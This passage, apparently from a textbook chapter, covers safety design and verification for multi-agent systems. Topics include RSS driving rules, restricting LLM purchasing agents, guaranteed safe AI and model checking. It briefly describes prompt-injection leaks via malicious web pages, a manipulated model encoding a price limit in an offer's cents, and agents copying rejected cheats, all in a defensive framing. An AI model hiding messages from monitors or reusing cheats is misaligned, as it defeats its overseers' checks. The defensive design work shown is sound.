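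For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rear car must keep a distance that is sufficient in the worst case the rules consider. In that case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules assume it can. The rear car accelerates until it responds, and then brakes only as hard as the rules require. The minimum distance is

d = v_r t + ½at² + (v_r + at)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative, where

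- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars,
- t is the rear car's response time,
- a is its greatest acceleration during that time,
- b_min is the least braking it must then apply, and
- b_max is the hardest braking the rules assume from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Before it responds, the rear car covers 10.4 m and speeds up to 21.5 m/s. It then needs 21.5²/8 = 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The minimum distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m.

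The formula compares only where the cars stop, because b_max is larger than b_min. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or when both cars have stopped.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 68 m |
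| Rear car takes 1 s to respond | 63 m |
| Rear car always brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m |

If the rules assume the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and it brakes at 10 m/s², the gap is 5 m too short. In the worst case, the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. A regulator could prevent this by raising b_max, the hardest braking the rules assume, but every increase makes traffic slower or sparser. At 30 m/s, the example's values already require a gap of 83 m, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that highway drivers commonly keep less than 45 m. Other drivers would probably keep moving into such a large gap.

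Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, which could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry and icy roads. In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that defines a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that safety models for automated driving must consider.

### Why cars that comply do not collide

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the minimum distance. The rear car must then make a "proper response". It may accelerate at up to *a* for *t* seconds, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe or it has stopped. If it stops while the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

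The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is by induction, from one safe moment to the next, and assumes for now that cars never reverse. The rear car starts to drive only when the gap is safe. There can be no collision while the gap stays safe, because the gap would have to become dangerous first. If it does become dangerous, it was at least the minimum distance until that moment, which by definition leaves enough room for a proper response. The rear car therefore either gets back to a safe gap or stops without a collision. When the gap is next safe and the car is moving, the same argument applies again. The proof about the conceding rule in the monitor negotiation had a similar structure, since every offer below the limit led to another offer below it.

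With this structure, the car does not need to work out the distant consequences of each action. It can take any action while the gap is safe, but must respond properly once the gap becomes dangerous.

With many cars on the road, each car calculates its proper response to every other car separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because the rules never conflict. If they also required a car to speed up whenever another approached quickly from behind, a car between two others might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

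On a road with several lanes, two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Whichever gap became unsafe last determines the response. When a car moves towards another beside it, the sideways gap becomes unsafe last, so the car must stop moving sideways. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the rules to junctions, pedestrians and road users hidden from view, and prove that no collisions occur if everyone complies.

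Other researchers have since made parts of the argument more rigorous. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats RSS as a set of obligations and permissions and gives the rules a formulation in logic, which they had lacked, so that their consequences can be derived. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, to prove that cars following the lengthwise rules do not collide. The study then translated the model into Python for simulation, in a way that preserves the proof, and used monitors derived from the model to measure how well the simulated driving agreed with it.

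RSS guarantees less than a useful social law in one respect, since it doesn't ensure that any car reaches its destination, and cars that all stay parked comply with it. Cars that avoid collisions can still cause traffic jams together. In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis (2023) considers it an open question how far designers can turn requirements on a whole system into requirements on each agent.

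### When others break the rules

A car surrounded by other cars cannot ensure that none of them will hit it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore guarantees only that a car that complies with it will not be responsible for a collision. A driver is responsible for a collision if they failed to respond properly to the danger that preceded it.

A complying driver must still make up for some of other people's mistakes. When another car does not respond properly and a collision is likely, the complying car must brake or swerve if it can do so without breaking its obligations to anyone else. A driver with a green light must brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough distance to stop.

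Sometimes nobody in a collision is clearly responsible. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the one in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car. The follower may not have room to stop before hitting the stationary car. RSS allows the follower to assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from anything ahead, because traffic could not flow normally otherwise. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision.

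Similarly, the firm buying monitors could lose money to a seller who breaks the marketplace's rules, even if its own agent follows all of them. A record of who broke the rules then helps the firm only if somebody can make the seller pay.

The guarantee also depends on what the car perceives. Its sensors may miss a dangerous situation or report one that does not exist, in which case the car may brake hard for no reason with another close behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for less than one such mistake in a billion hours, and propose three separately built sensing systems that decide by majority. If each system makes each type of mistake with probability at most *p*, the probability that the majority makes a mistake of either type is at most

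6cp²,

where *c* limits how much more often two systems fail together than they would if their failures were independent. With *p* at one in 100,000 and *c* at 1, the bound is 0.6 in a billion, which meets the target. If *c* is 100, the bound is 60 in a billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that *c* should be small because bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. That is plausible, but the guarantee is only as good as the evidence for *c*.

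### Predictable motion and legible motion

Even when all agents follow the same rules, an observer may want to know where one is heading. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that help. A robot's motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early from the motion. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

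Suppose a warehouse robot has to go to one of two shelves 10 m ahead, one 3 m to the left and the other 3 m to the right. The most predictable path to the left-hand shelf is a straight line of 10.4 m. But for the first few metres, this path is close to the one the robot would take to the right-hand shelf. The robot could instead veer 3 m to the left while advancing 4 m, then go straight ahead. This path is 11 m long and less predictable to someone who knows the goal, but it makes the goal clear sooner.

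In a simple model, the observer assumes that robots prefer short paths. It gives each shelf a weight of e^(−x), where *x* is the number of extra metres the robot will have travelled if it now goes straight to that shelf. After 5 m on the straight path, *x* is 0 for the left-hand shelf and 1.4 for the right-hand one, so the observer gives the left-hand shelf a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)), or 80%. After 5 m on the other path, the left-hand shelf's probability is 92%.

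In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), people with no experience of robots judged robot motions that were exaggerated to different degrees to make the goal clearer. Exaggeration made the motions more legible up to a certain limit. Beyond it, the motions became confusing, and people felt much less sure that they knew what the robot intended.

A buying agent can likewise make its goal legible to an honest seller by stating early that it wants 200 monitors delivered to one address, without revealing its price limit.

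### How others can exploit predictability

People can take advantage of an agent if they know how it will respond. Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* to study pedestrians who meet cautious self-driving cars. The situation resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, the pedestrian in the model gives way to a car with a human driver but crosses in front of a self-driving one.

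Suppose, for illustration, that crossing immediately is worth $1 to a pedestrian and that being hit is as bad as losing $100,000. If human drivers fail to stop once in 10,000 times, crossing has an expected cost of $10, so the pedestrian waits. If self-driving cars fail to stop once in 10 million, the expected cost is one cent, so the pedestrian crosses.

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) suggests that pedestrians could cross at will and that self-driving cars might cut in front of one another, since they can rely on the other car to brake. RSS does not remove this incentive, because a car must still stop for a pedestrian without priority who steps into the road far enough ahead.

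Millard-Ball's result comes from a model, and it holds only if the car has enough distance to brake and, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out, pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves. He does not treat the outcome as purely harmful. City planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement, but they could also create streets that give pedestrians priority.

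A simpler form of the problem arises when a guard must protect two doors but can watch only one at a time. If the guard always watches the left door, a thief who knows this can always get in through the right one. A guard who chooses a door each night by tossing a fair coin stops the thief half the time, whichever door the thief picks.

### Public policies with random draws

The guard can announce the policy of tossing a coin without making the thief's task any easier, because the result of each toss stays secret. An agent can therefore be predictable, in the sense that everyone knows the probabilities of its actions, without anyone being able to exploit its next action.

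The probabilities should depend on how much money is behind each door. Suppose there is $10,000 behind the left door and $2,500 behind the right one. If the guard chooses a door by flipping a fair coin, the thief can expect $5,000 by always trying the left door. If the guard watches the left door 80% of the time, the thief can expect 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000 on the left and 0.8 × $2,500 = $2,000 on the right. Any other probability would let the thief expect more than $2,000 from one of the doors.

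This protection fails if the thief can see where the guard is before choosing a door, or can work out the result of the toss. A program that draws its random numbers from a guessable starting value is as easy to exploit as one that always makes the same choice. The owner can still record and replay each draw, so an agent can be unpredictable to outsiders without making its faults harder to trace.

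Publicity can even help the agent. Suppose a seller can gain $2,400 by padding the firm's bill, but will lose $5,000 in future business and gain nothing if the firm checks the invoice. Padding doesn't pay if

q × $5,000 > (1 − q) × $2,400,

where *q* is the probability of a check. The firm therefore needs to check slightly more than 32% of invoices. If it announces that it checks a random third of them, a seller who believes the announcement and cares only about money has no reason to pad the bill. A secret policy with the same probability might not deter anyone.

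But randomness does not solve the cars' problem. To deter the pedestrian in the example, a car would have to fail to brake in more than one of every 100,000 encounters, and it would eventually hit someone. An agent should therefore always follow its safety rules and choose at random only among the actions they permit.

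## Designing the agent so that it can be analysed

A designer can show that an agent will always follow its safety rules only if something in its construction makes it do so. A language model's weights are little help here. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model has a few billion parameters, far more than formal tools can usefully handle. Designers therefore tend to leave the model unanalysed and limit what it can do, what it knows or what it decides. The bluntest method is to take away tools. The most ambitious would let the model propose anything but require a proof of safety before a proposal takes effect.

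### Fewer tools and a narrower task

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any unknown counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. A hostile seller may manipulate the agent's language model, but it gains access only to the agent's tools. The organisation should therefore choose tools that cannot do serious harm, even in combination.

The agent might need only two tools to buy the monitors. One sends an offer consisting of a price and a quantity. The other submits a single order on a fixed form, for at most 200 units at no more than $180 each. Anyone who reads the form can see that the agent cannot order more than $36,000 worth of goods. The offer tool should not accept free text, because the agent could then promise to sign a service contract, and the seller might hold the firm to that promise.

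The designer has to consider combinations of actions, because actions that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Bellay, Balint and colleagues point out in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (2025) that an agent forbidden to target civilians may still do so by performing "look" and "shoot" as separate actions. They also mention a tool labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. A short list of tools makes it practical to test what each one does.

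Reid and colleagues also recommend structured handoffs, in which agents pass information to one another in a format fixed in advance. The firm's format might have fields for the unit price, extra charges, quantity and delivery date. Software can then reject a quote whose "extra charges" field is empty, though it can't check whether a zero in that field is correct.

A narrow agent can still act on outdated authority. In an example from the same study, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000, realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The order tool should therefore look up the limit when the agent commits to a deal.

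Testers can attack such a design by playing the counterparty (adversarial testing) or by playing the agent's own language model and trying to escape the restrictions placed on it (containment testing). Containment testing is especially useful here because its results don't depend on how well the current model behaves.

An agent designed this way is much less general. The firm's agent, for example, could no longer offer a seller a higher price in return for faster delivery. Reid and colleagues think this approach suits straightforward tasks that need a little more flexibility than ordinary software has, such as processing claims or helping customers choose from a catalogue.

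### Dividing capabilities among components

If a task needs more tools than one agent can safely hold, the designer can divide them among several agents. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) starts from the observation that many harms require several capabilities at once. To leak secrets, for example, an agent needs access to private data, a way for outsiders to give it instructions, and a way to send messages out. An agent that reads private mail, browses the web and sends messages has all three, so a malicious web page may be able to make it send the mail to a stranger.

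Hyland and colleagues propose giving each capability to a different component. One summarises the private data under strict rules, another reads untrusted text in a sandbox, and a third sends only approved messages. A leak then has to cross an interface between components, where software can log, filter or block it.

The firm could use one language model to read quotes and another, which has the price limit, to choose offers. Neither needs the firm's bank details. Reid and colleagues describe a way to keep such data from a model altogether, in which the model writes a placeholder and separate software inserts the real value only where the recipient is authorised to see it.

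The split may still fail because, as Hyland and colleagues stress, a system can be unsafe even if every component keeps its own contract. For example, one component could calculate offers by the conceding rule from the monitor negotiation while another sends only prices. Neither states the limit, but if the offers are $150, $159 and $165.30, a seller can see that the second increase is 70% of the first. If the pattern continues, the remaining increases add up to $14.70, which puts the limit at $180. Rounding the offers to the nearest $5 makes them $150, $160 and $165, and the same calculation then gives the wrong limit, $170.

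A manipulated model could also hide a message on purpose. For example, the 80 cents in an ordinary-looking offer of $150.80 could encode the last two digits of the limit. An offer between $100 and $180 in whole cents has 8,001 possible values, so it can carry almost 13 bits of information. Restricting offers to steps of $5 leaves 17 values, or about four bits.

Delegation can also reconnect components that the designer separated. To look for such connections, the designer can draw an arrow for every message that one component may send to another, and mark the arrows that are checked. If unmarked arrows lead from untrusted text to the private data and on to the outside world, the separation gives no protection. Components that can recruit other agents while running create connections that the drawing doesn't show, so the designer should either forbid recruitment or route every new connection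 through a check. A shared record is also a connection. In Vaid's experiments, some agents copied cheats from a shared record even after a reviewer had rejected those cheats.

Checks fail if the checker tends to miss the same errors that the component makes. For example, if a model wrote a bad order 2% of the time, a checker that independently missed one bad order in 20 would let through one bad order in every 1,000 orders written. A checker that ran on the same model and missed four-fifths of the bad orders would let through 16.

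Hyland and colleagues argue for this kind of design without experimental results, and they list a fair comparison with single-model systems as an open problem. They also acknowledge that a division of labour can omit a necessary step or send work to the wrong component. Every restriction on messages also loses information. If the reader may pass on only prices and dates, it cannot pass on an honest seller's warning that the monitors are about to be discontinued.

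### A small explicit core that decides

An agent split into components is easier to check when the component that makes commitments on the firm's behalf is not a language model. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes systems in which a small program makes the important choices and other software carries them out. In an unmanned aircraft, for example, the autopilot flies to a destination, and the small program steps in only to choose a new destination or respond to a fault.

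The program consists of explicit beliefs, goals and plans. In one of their examples, if the agent's goal is to eat, and it believes that it has money but no food, it goes to the shop, buys food, goes home and eats. A plan for the monitor purchase might be:

Goal: buy the monitors.
Beliefs: the full price is at most $180 a unit; the order contains no other commitment.
Action: submit the order.

Fisher and colleagues propose to verify that the agent never chooses an option that it believes to be unsafe. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, express the change in logic. The usual safety property is

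always (not bad),

and they replace it with

always (the agent believes: not bad).

This formula requires the agent to believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent that has not checked for extra charges does not satisfy it, even though the agent does not believe that the price is too high.

Fisher and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the outside world out of the proof. First, no model of the real world is precise enough to predict an action's effects with certainty. Second, people judge one another similarly, regarding someone as acting safely if they competently make the safest choice that the available information allows. The method also distinguishes an agent that caused harm because its information was wrong from one that knew of the danger and went ahead.

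Such proofs are feasible because the core bases its decisions on a few yes-or-no facts. Dennis and colleagues use a model checker to try every combination of information that could reach the agent, however unlikely. If the firm's ordering program depends on four beliefs, there are 16 combinations. Twenty beliefs give about a million, and the agent's changing goals and plans multiply the cases further, so the core has to stay small.

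Fisher and colleagues list search-and-rescue robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft among the applications. For unmanned aircraft, *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that researchers encoded the UK Civil Aviation Authority's Rules of the Air and verified that the deciding agent always follows them. One general rule of the air is that two aircraft approaching head-on should each turn right. Such a proof can establish that the agent turns right whenever it believes another aircraft is approaching head-on. Flight tests and simulation are needed to check whether its sensors detect the other aircraft in time.

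Engineers still use this design. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it partly because the checker examines the same program code that the agent will run. A proof about a separate model could miss a coding error. The check is finished before the agent runs, so it does not slow the agent down.

When there are several agents, Dennis and colleagues check each one separately and then combine the results by deduction. This addresses the problem that each contract can hold without the contracts together guaranteeing what the whole system should do. The method works for the firm's own components, but for the sellers' agents the deduction has to rely on assumptions.

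In the monitor purchase, the weak point is the source of the beliefs. If a language model reads the seller's messages and reports "full price: $175" but misses a $12 charge in a footnote, the core will place the order. Testing the model on ordinary quotes would give an error rate, but a hostile seller will write quotes the model is likely to misread. It is safer for the core to calculate the total from its own order form and treat the deal as agreed only when the seller accepts that form.

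An explicit core can contain only what people, or a program working for them, can write down as rules. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist, who could typically program a method for steering a rocket but not the method they use to recognise their mother. The firm can write rules for price limits and permitted commitments. Judging whether a seller's excuse for a late delivery is believable is more like recognising a face, so the firm must leave that to a language model or a person.

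### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a core's decisions does not cover what those decisions cause. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about effects as well. Their proposal has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including how uncertain that description is.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. (They use "safety" more broadly than in "safety property".)
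- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a reliable upper bound on the probability that it does not.

The AI system can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only after they pass the verifier. A few hundred lines of code are enough to check a proof, even if the proof is hard to find. People can therefore rely on the result without understanding the AI system or the proof.

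The case for the proposal is strongest where someone is actively looking for failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. A seller may likewise be better than the firm's testers at finding messages that make the agent fail. A proof that covers every message holds however hard the seller searches. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. A proof's assumptions are also explicit, so regulators and other outsiders can challenge them.

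Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He thinks an earlier suggestion, that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove each sequence safe for humans, would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Even a model that predicts well may not be enough. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.

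Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model does not have to be exact, as long as everything in it is true. For example, it can specify that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting its value. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour in the same way. They would set out limits on it, such as the marketplace's $10 cap on extra charges, and prove that the specification holds for all behaviour within those limits.

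Such caution can also rule out useful actions. Ammann suggests that a DNA check could block any virus with a protein that might help it enter a human cell, without simulating a human body, but this would also block some useful gene therapies. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replies that the machine could make only sequences that a safety board has approved. This is workable, but it makes the machine safe by narrowing its task and leaves the judgement about biology to the board.

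Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such models can be both true and informative enough to be useful, and he described the whole agenda as "vaporware". He also complained that its advocates discuss feasibility only for closed, well-understood domains, but argue that guarantees are necessary for AI in general. Ammann partly concedes this. She considers the approach a good fit for electrical grids and supply chains, but a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. By that standard, it suits the firm's ordering and payment systems much better than its conversations with sellers.

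How long a guarantee has to last also matters. Suppose the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, given that it was right until then. An agent that is safe according to the model will then be safe in reality over *n* steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.1%, this is 98% for a purchase of 20 steps, but 37% for 1,000 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an agent for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. Determining ε is harder. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models whose simplifications have a measurable error, but that measurement, too, goes out of date if sellers change their methods.

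Ammann also proposes a remedy for hidden messages in verified outputs. If the verifier requires a proof that only one output meets the specification, the AI system can only give that output or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of its own choosing. This would stop a model from coding the price limit into the cents of an offer, but a seller could still work out the limit from the conceding rule, because the specified offers reveal it.

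### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this approach through a programme with a budget of £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. In early 2024, ARIA originally planned to demonstrate advanced AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

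The programme has since changed course, moving £18 million from training specialised AI models to software tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, so there was less reason to pay a team to train specialised models. Ammann, now the director, adds in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will run until the end of 2027.

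ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical applications and turned to cybersecurity first. An American military research programme set a good precedent in that field when its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Software is also an easier subject than a market or a human body, because engineers can specify precisely how it should work. Even Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop verified software, though not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

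Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, so that people will have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. The new plan still lists energy, transport and supply chains as later applications, but the programme has not yet shown that its methods can guarantee how an agent will behave among unfamiliar agents.

### Questions for a design review

A reviewer does not need to follow every proof to find out what a design depends on. A good first question is which component can cause the harm. To answer it, the reviewer can imagine each component in turn under a hostile seller's control. For a version of the monitor buyer with two language models and an explicit ordering program, the results might be:

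| Component under hostile control | Worst result |
|---|---|
| Model that reads quotes | The firm misses good deals or pursues bad ones |
| Model that chooses offers | The seller learns the price limit and charges $180 |
| Ordering program | The firm spends up to $36,000 on bad terms or useless goods |
| Payment system | The firm loses whatever its bank will pay out |

The reviewer should then identify, for each property, the smallest part that people must trust. For the $36,000 ceiling, it is the payment system and whoever sets its limit. For the rule against service contracts, it is the ordering program and its form. If the ordering program relies on the reading model to report extra charges, the firm must also trust that model, with its billions of parameters. Each belief in the core is therefore worth tracing back to its source.

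Restricting the agent means giving up some of its ability. The firm can estimate this loss by running the restricted agent on records of past purchases and counting the good deals it would have refused. If an offer bundled with a service contract would have saved $1,200 in each of 10 purchases out of 100, a ban on bundles costs $120 per purchase on average. The ban is worth having if unwanted contracts would otherwise cost more than that. The firm should also count how often staff complete a purchase by hand because the agent refused it. If they do this often, they may ask for wider permissions, and each new permission needs another review.

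## Proving limits on behaviour before deployment

The firm's two refund agents could break the $300 daily limit if both read a customer's total at the same moment and then pay $90 each. To prevent this, the firm can let only one agent at a time use the customer's record. Model checking can establish before deployment whether a set of rules keeps refunds within the limit, by searching every situation that a model of the agents can reach.

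Suppose an agent is always idle (I), waiting for the record (W) or using it (U), and the agents take steps one at a time, in any order. The firm's programmer writes these rules:

- An idle agent may start waiting if nobody is using the record.
- A waiting agent may start using the record.
- An agent that is using the record may finish and become idle.

The safety property is that two agents never use the record at once. The agents have nine joint states, from II (both idle) to UU (both using the record), and the property forbids UU. The model checker starts from II and lists every state reachable in one step. It repeats this for each new state until it reaches UU or finds no new states.

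The programmer's rules are faulty because an agent checks whether the record is free only when it starts to wait. In a corrected version, an idle agent may start waiting at any time, but a waiting agent may start using the record only if no other agent is using it. Checking the record and starting to use it are a single step, so nothing can happen between them. The table shows what each search finds.

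| Steps from the start | New states, faulty rules | New states, corrected rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | II | II |
| 1 | WI, IW | WI, IW |
| 2 | WW, UI, IU | WW, UI, IU |
| 3 | UW, WU | UW, WU |
| 4 | UU | none |

With the faulty rules, the model checker reaches UU and returns the path II, WI, WW, UW, UU as a counterexample, a trace that breaks the property. Both agents find the record free and start waiting, the first starts using it, and then the second does too. Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault, because it appears only if the second agent starts waiting before the first starts using the record.

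With the corrected rules, the search ends after finding eight states, and UU is not among them. Every step from these states leads to one of the same eight, so the agents can run for ever without breaking the property.

### State explosion

Adding agents soon makes this search much larger, a problem known as state explosion. With three states each, ten agents have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, and twenty have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The agents cannot reach all of these. Under the corrected rules, at most one agent is using the record, and each of the others is either idle or waiting. The number of reachable states for *n* agents is therefore

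2ⁿ + n × 2ⁿ⁻¹.

This gives 8 states for two agents, 6,144 for ten and about 11.5 million for twenty. Each further agent more than doubles the number.

Symbolic model checkers reduce the work by representing large sets of states as formulas. For example, "at most one agent is using the record" describes all 11.5 million states in one line. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a symbolic tool that checks whether a group of agents has a strategy that guarantees some outcome. The tool significantly outperformed a state-by-state search on artificial benchmarks and a cybersecurity scenario. It also checked finite runs much faster than infinite ones, which suits tasks such as a single purchase. But the user still has to specify the number of agents.

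### Counting agents instead of naming them

The property depends only on how many agents are using the record, not on which ones. If all the agents follow the same rules, a model checker can replace the list of each agent's state with counts of how many are idle, waiting and using the record. This technique, called counter abstraction, reduces 11.5 million reachable states to 41 for twenty agents under the corrected rules. There are 21 states in which nobody is using the record, because between 0 and 20 agents may be waiting, and 20 in which one agent is using it, because between 0 and 19 others may be waiting.

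The model checker can cover every number of agents at once if it records each of the three counts only as "none", "one" or "several" (two or more). The counts then have at most 27 combinations, however many agents the firm runs. Under the corrected rules, an agent can start using the record only when the count of users is "none", and that count then becomes "one". No step changes the count of users to "several", so the property holds for any number of agents. It also holds if agents come and go, because a new agent starts idle and a departing agent only lowers a count.

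Coarse counting loses information. If one of "several" waiting agents leaves, either one or several may remain, and the model checker has to check both cases. It may then report a violation that the real agents cannot produce. Counting also requires the agents to be interchangeable, so a firm with four types of refund agent needs four sets of counts.

### When checking a few agents is enough

For some systems, checking whether a property holds for a small number of agents is enough to determine whether it holds for every larger number. In *Cutoff Techniques in the Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2014) define a cutoff as a number *c* such that a property holds for *c* agents exactly when it holds for every larger number.

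Kouvaros and Lomuscio use the example of a railway tunnel with a signal that should admit one train at a time. A train can enter or leave the tunnel only in a joint step with the signal's controller. They prove that in systems of this kind the cutoff is max(2, *m*), where *m* is the number of agents that the property mentions. The main condition is roughly that after the controller has followed one train's earlier joint steps, it always permits that train's next one.

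The corrected refund rules have the same structure, with the record in place of the tunnel. The property involves two agents, so the cutoff is 2, and the eight states in the table are enough to prove the property for any larger number of agents. A property that involves more agents needs a larger search. For instance, "101 agents never wait at once" is true of any system with 100 agents but may be false with 101.

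Researchers have found cutoffs for many kinds of system. *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (2026) traces early results to Emerson and Namjoshi, who studied identical processes arranged in a ring, and mentions later work on programs that create new threads as they run. But some systems have no cutoff. Kouvaros and Lomuscio give a small example in which a property can count the agents by counting how often the system goes round a loop.

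### How communication affects the answer

Safety for an unknown number of agents is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Bertrand, Bouyer and Staquet (2026), in *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games*, credit Apt and Kozen with the first such result and add that even simple properties are often undecidable when agents have individual identities. German and Sistla found an important exception for identical agents that have finitely many states and communicate only by rendezvous, where two agents take a step together.

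Small changes in how agents communicate can make a decidable problem undecidable, because a group of agents can serve as a computer's memory. If the agents can store and test numbers freely, they can simulate any program, and no algorithm can determine what every program will do.

*Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (Roupin, 2026) studies identical agents that share counters, as refund agents might share a count of remaining vouchers. Each agent can raise a counter, lower it if it is above zero, or test whether it is zero. Safety is undecidable in general, but it becomes decidable and takes fairly little computation to check if there is only one counter or no agent can test for zero.

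These results assume that every counter starts at zero. A counter that starts at one can represent a single permit to use the refund record. The first agent to take the permit then differs from all the others, and Roupin notes that this makes checking take more computation.

Other recent work extends the map to features that LLM agents commonly have:

- **Unlimited data.** Prices and customer numbers can take endlessly many values. *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (2026) finds that what it calls the constrained case is undecidable even with two shared registers and two private ones per agent. Limiting the agents to one shared register, or to one private register each, makes it decidable.
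- **Agents that start other agents.** *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026) considers processes that create further processes, which form a tree. With rendezvous and a fixed number of phases, safety is decidable, but the memory needed can grow exponentially.
- **Changing partners.** Abd Alrahman and Piterman (2021), in *Modelling and Verification of Reconfigurable Multi-Agent Systems*, model agents that choose recipients by conditions such as a robot's type and form new links as they work. Their model checking needs an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

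Asynchronous messages, which the recipient may read later, are a more serious obstacle. *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* notes that safety is undecidable when peers communicate this way, even if their number is fixed. LLM agents often send such messages. A designer can make the safety property depend only on a simple joint step, such as taking the permit for a record, and leave the agents' conversation out of the proof.

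### Agents that join and leave

In most of this work, the number of agents is unknown but stays the same during a run. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) lets agents join and leave at any moment. It sets no limit on how many may join, but assumes the number in any one run is finite.

They prove that checking such systems is undecidable. The number of agents in a certain state can represent a number in a program's memory. When an agent leaves, that number drops without warning. Even with such unreliable memory, no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program always halts from every starting state.

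Kouvaros and colleagues found a class of open systems for which an algorithm always gives an answer. In these systems, the effect of an agent's action cannot depend on whether other agents perform the same action at the same time. Some robot swarms work like this. The restriction rules out mutual exclusion, which the refund agents need because two agents that try to take the record at the same time must not both succeed.

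For systems in which only one action happens at a time, Kouvaros and colleagues offer a procedure whose answers are always correct, though it sometimes gives none. The procedure adds two states to each agent, "not yet joined" and "left", so that arrivals and departures become ordinary steps in a system with a fixed but unknown number of agents. It can then search for a cutoff.

They tested their tool on two examples, each with an unlimited number of agents. The model of the railway tunnel had 45 reachable states, and the tool built it in 0.0023 seconds. In the other example, robots on a short track had to stop in a target area despite imprecise sensors. That model had 1.49 million reachable states and took 30 seconds to build.

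The tool proved that two trains are never in the tunnel at once. It also found that a red signal may never turn green again, because a train can leave the system while in the tunnel. Similarly, if an agent crashes while using the refund record, other agents may never be able to use it. The firm could release the record after a minute without activity, but if the agent was only slow, two agents might then use the record at once. The model therefore has to include the time limit.

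### Searching backwards from a violation

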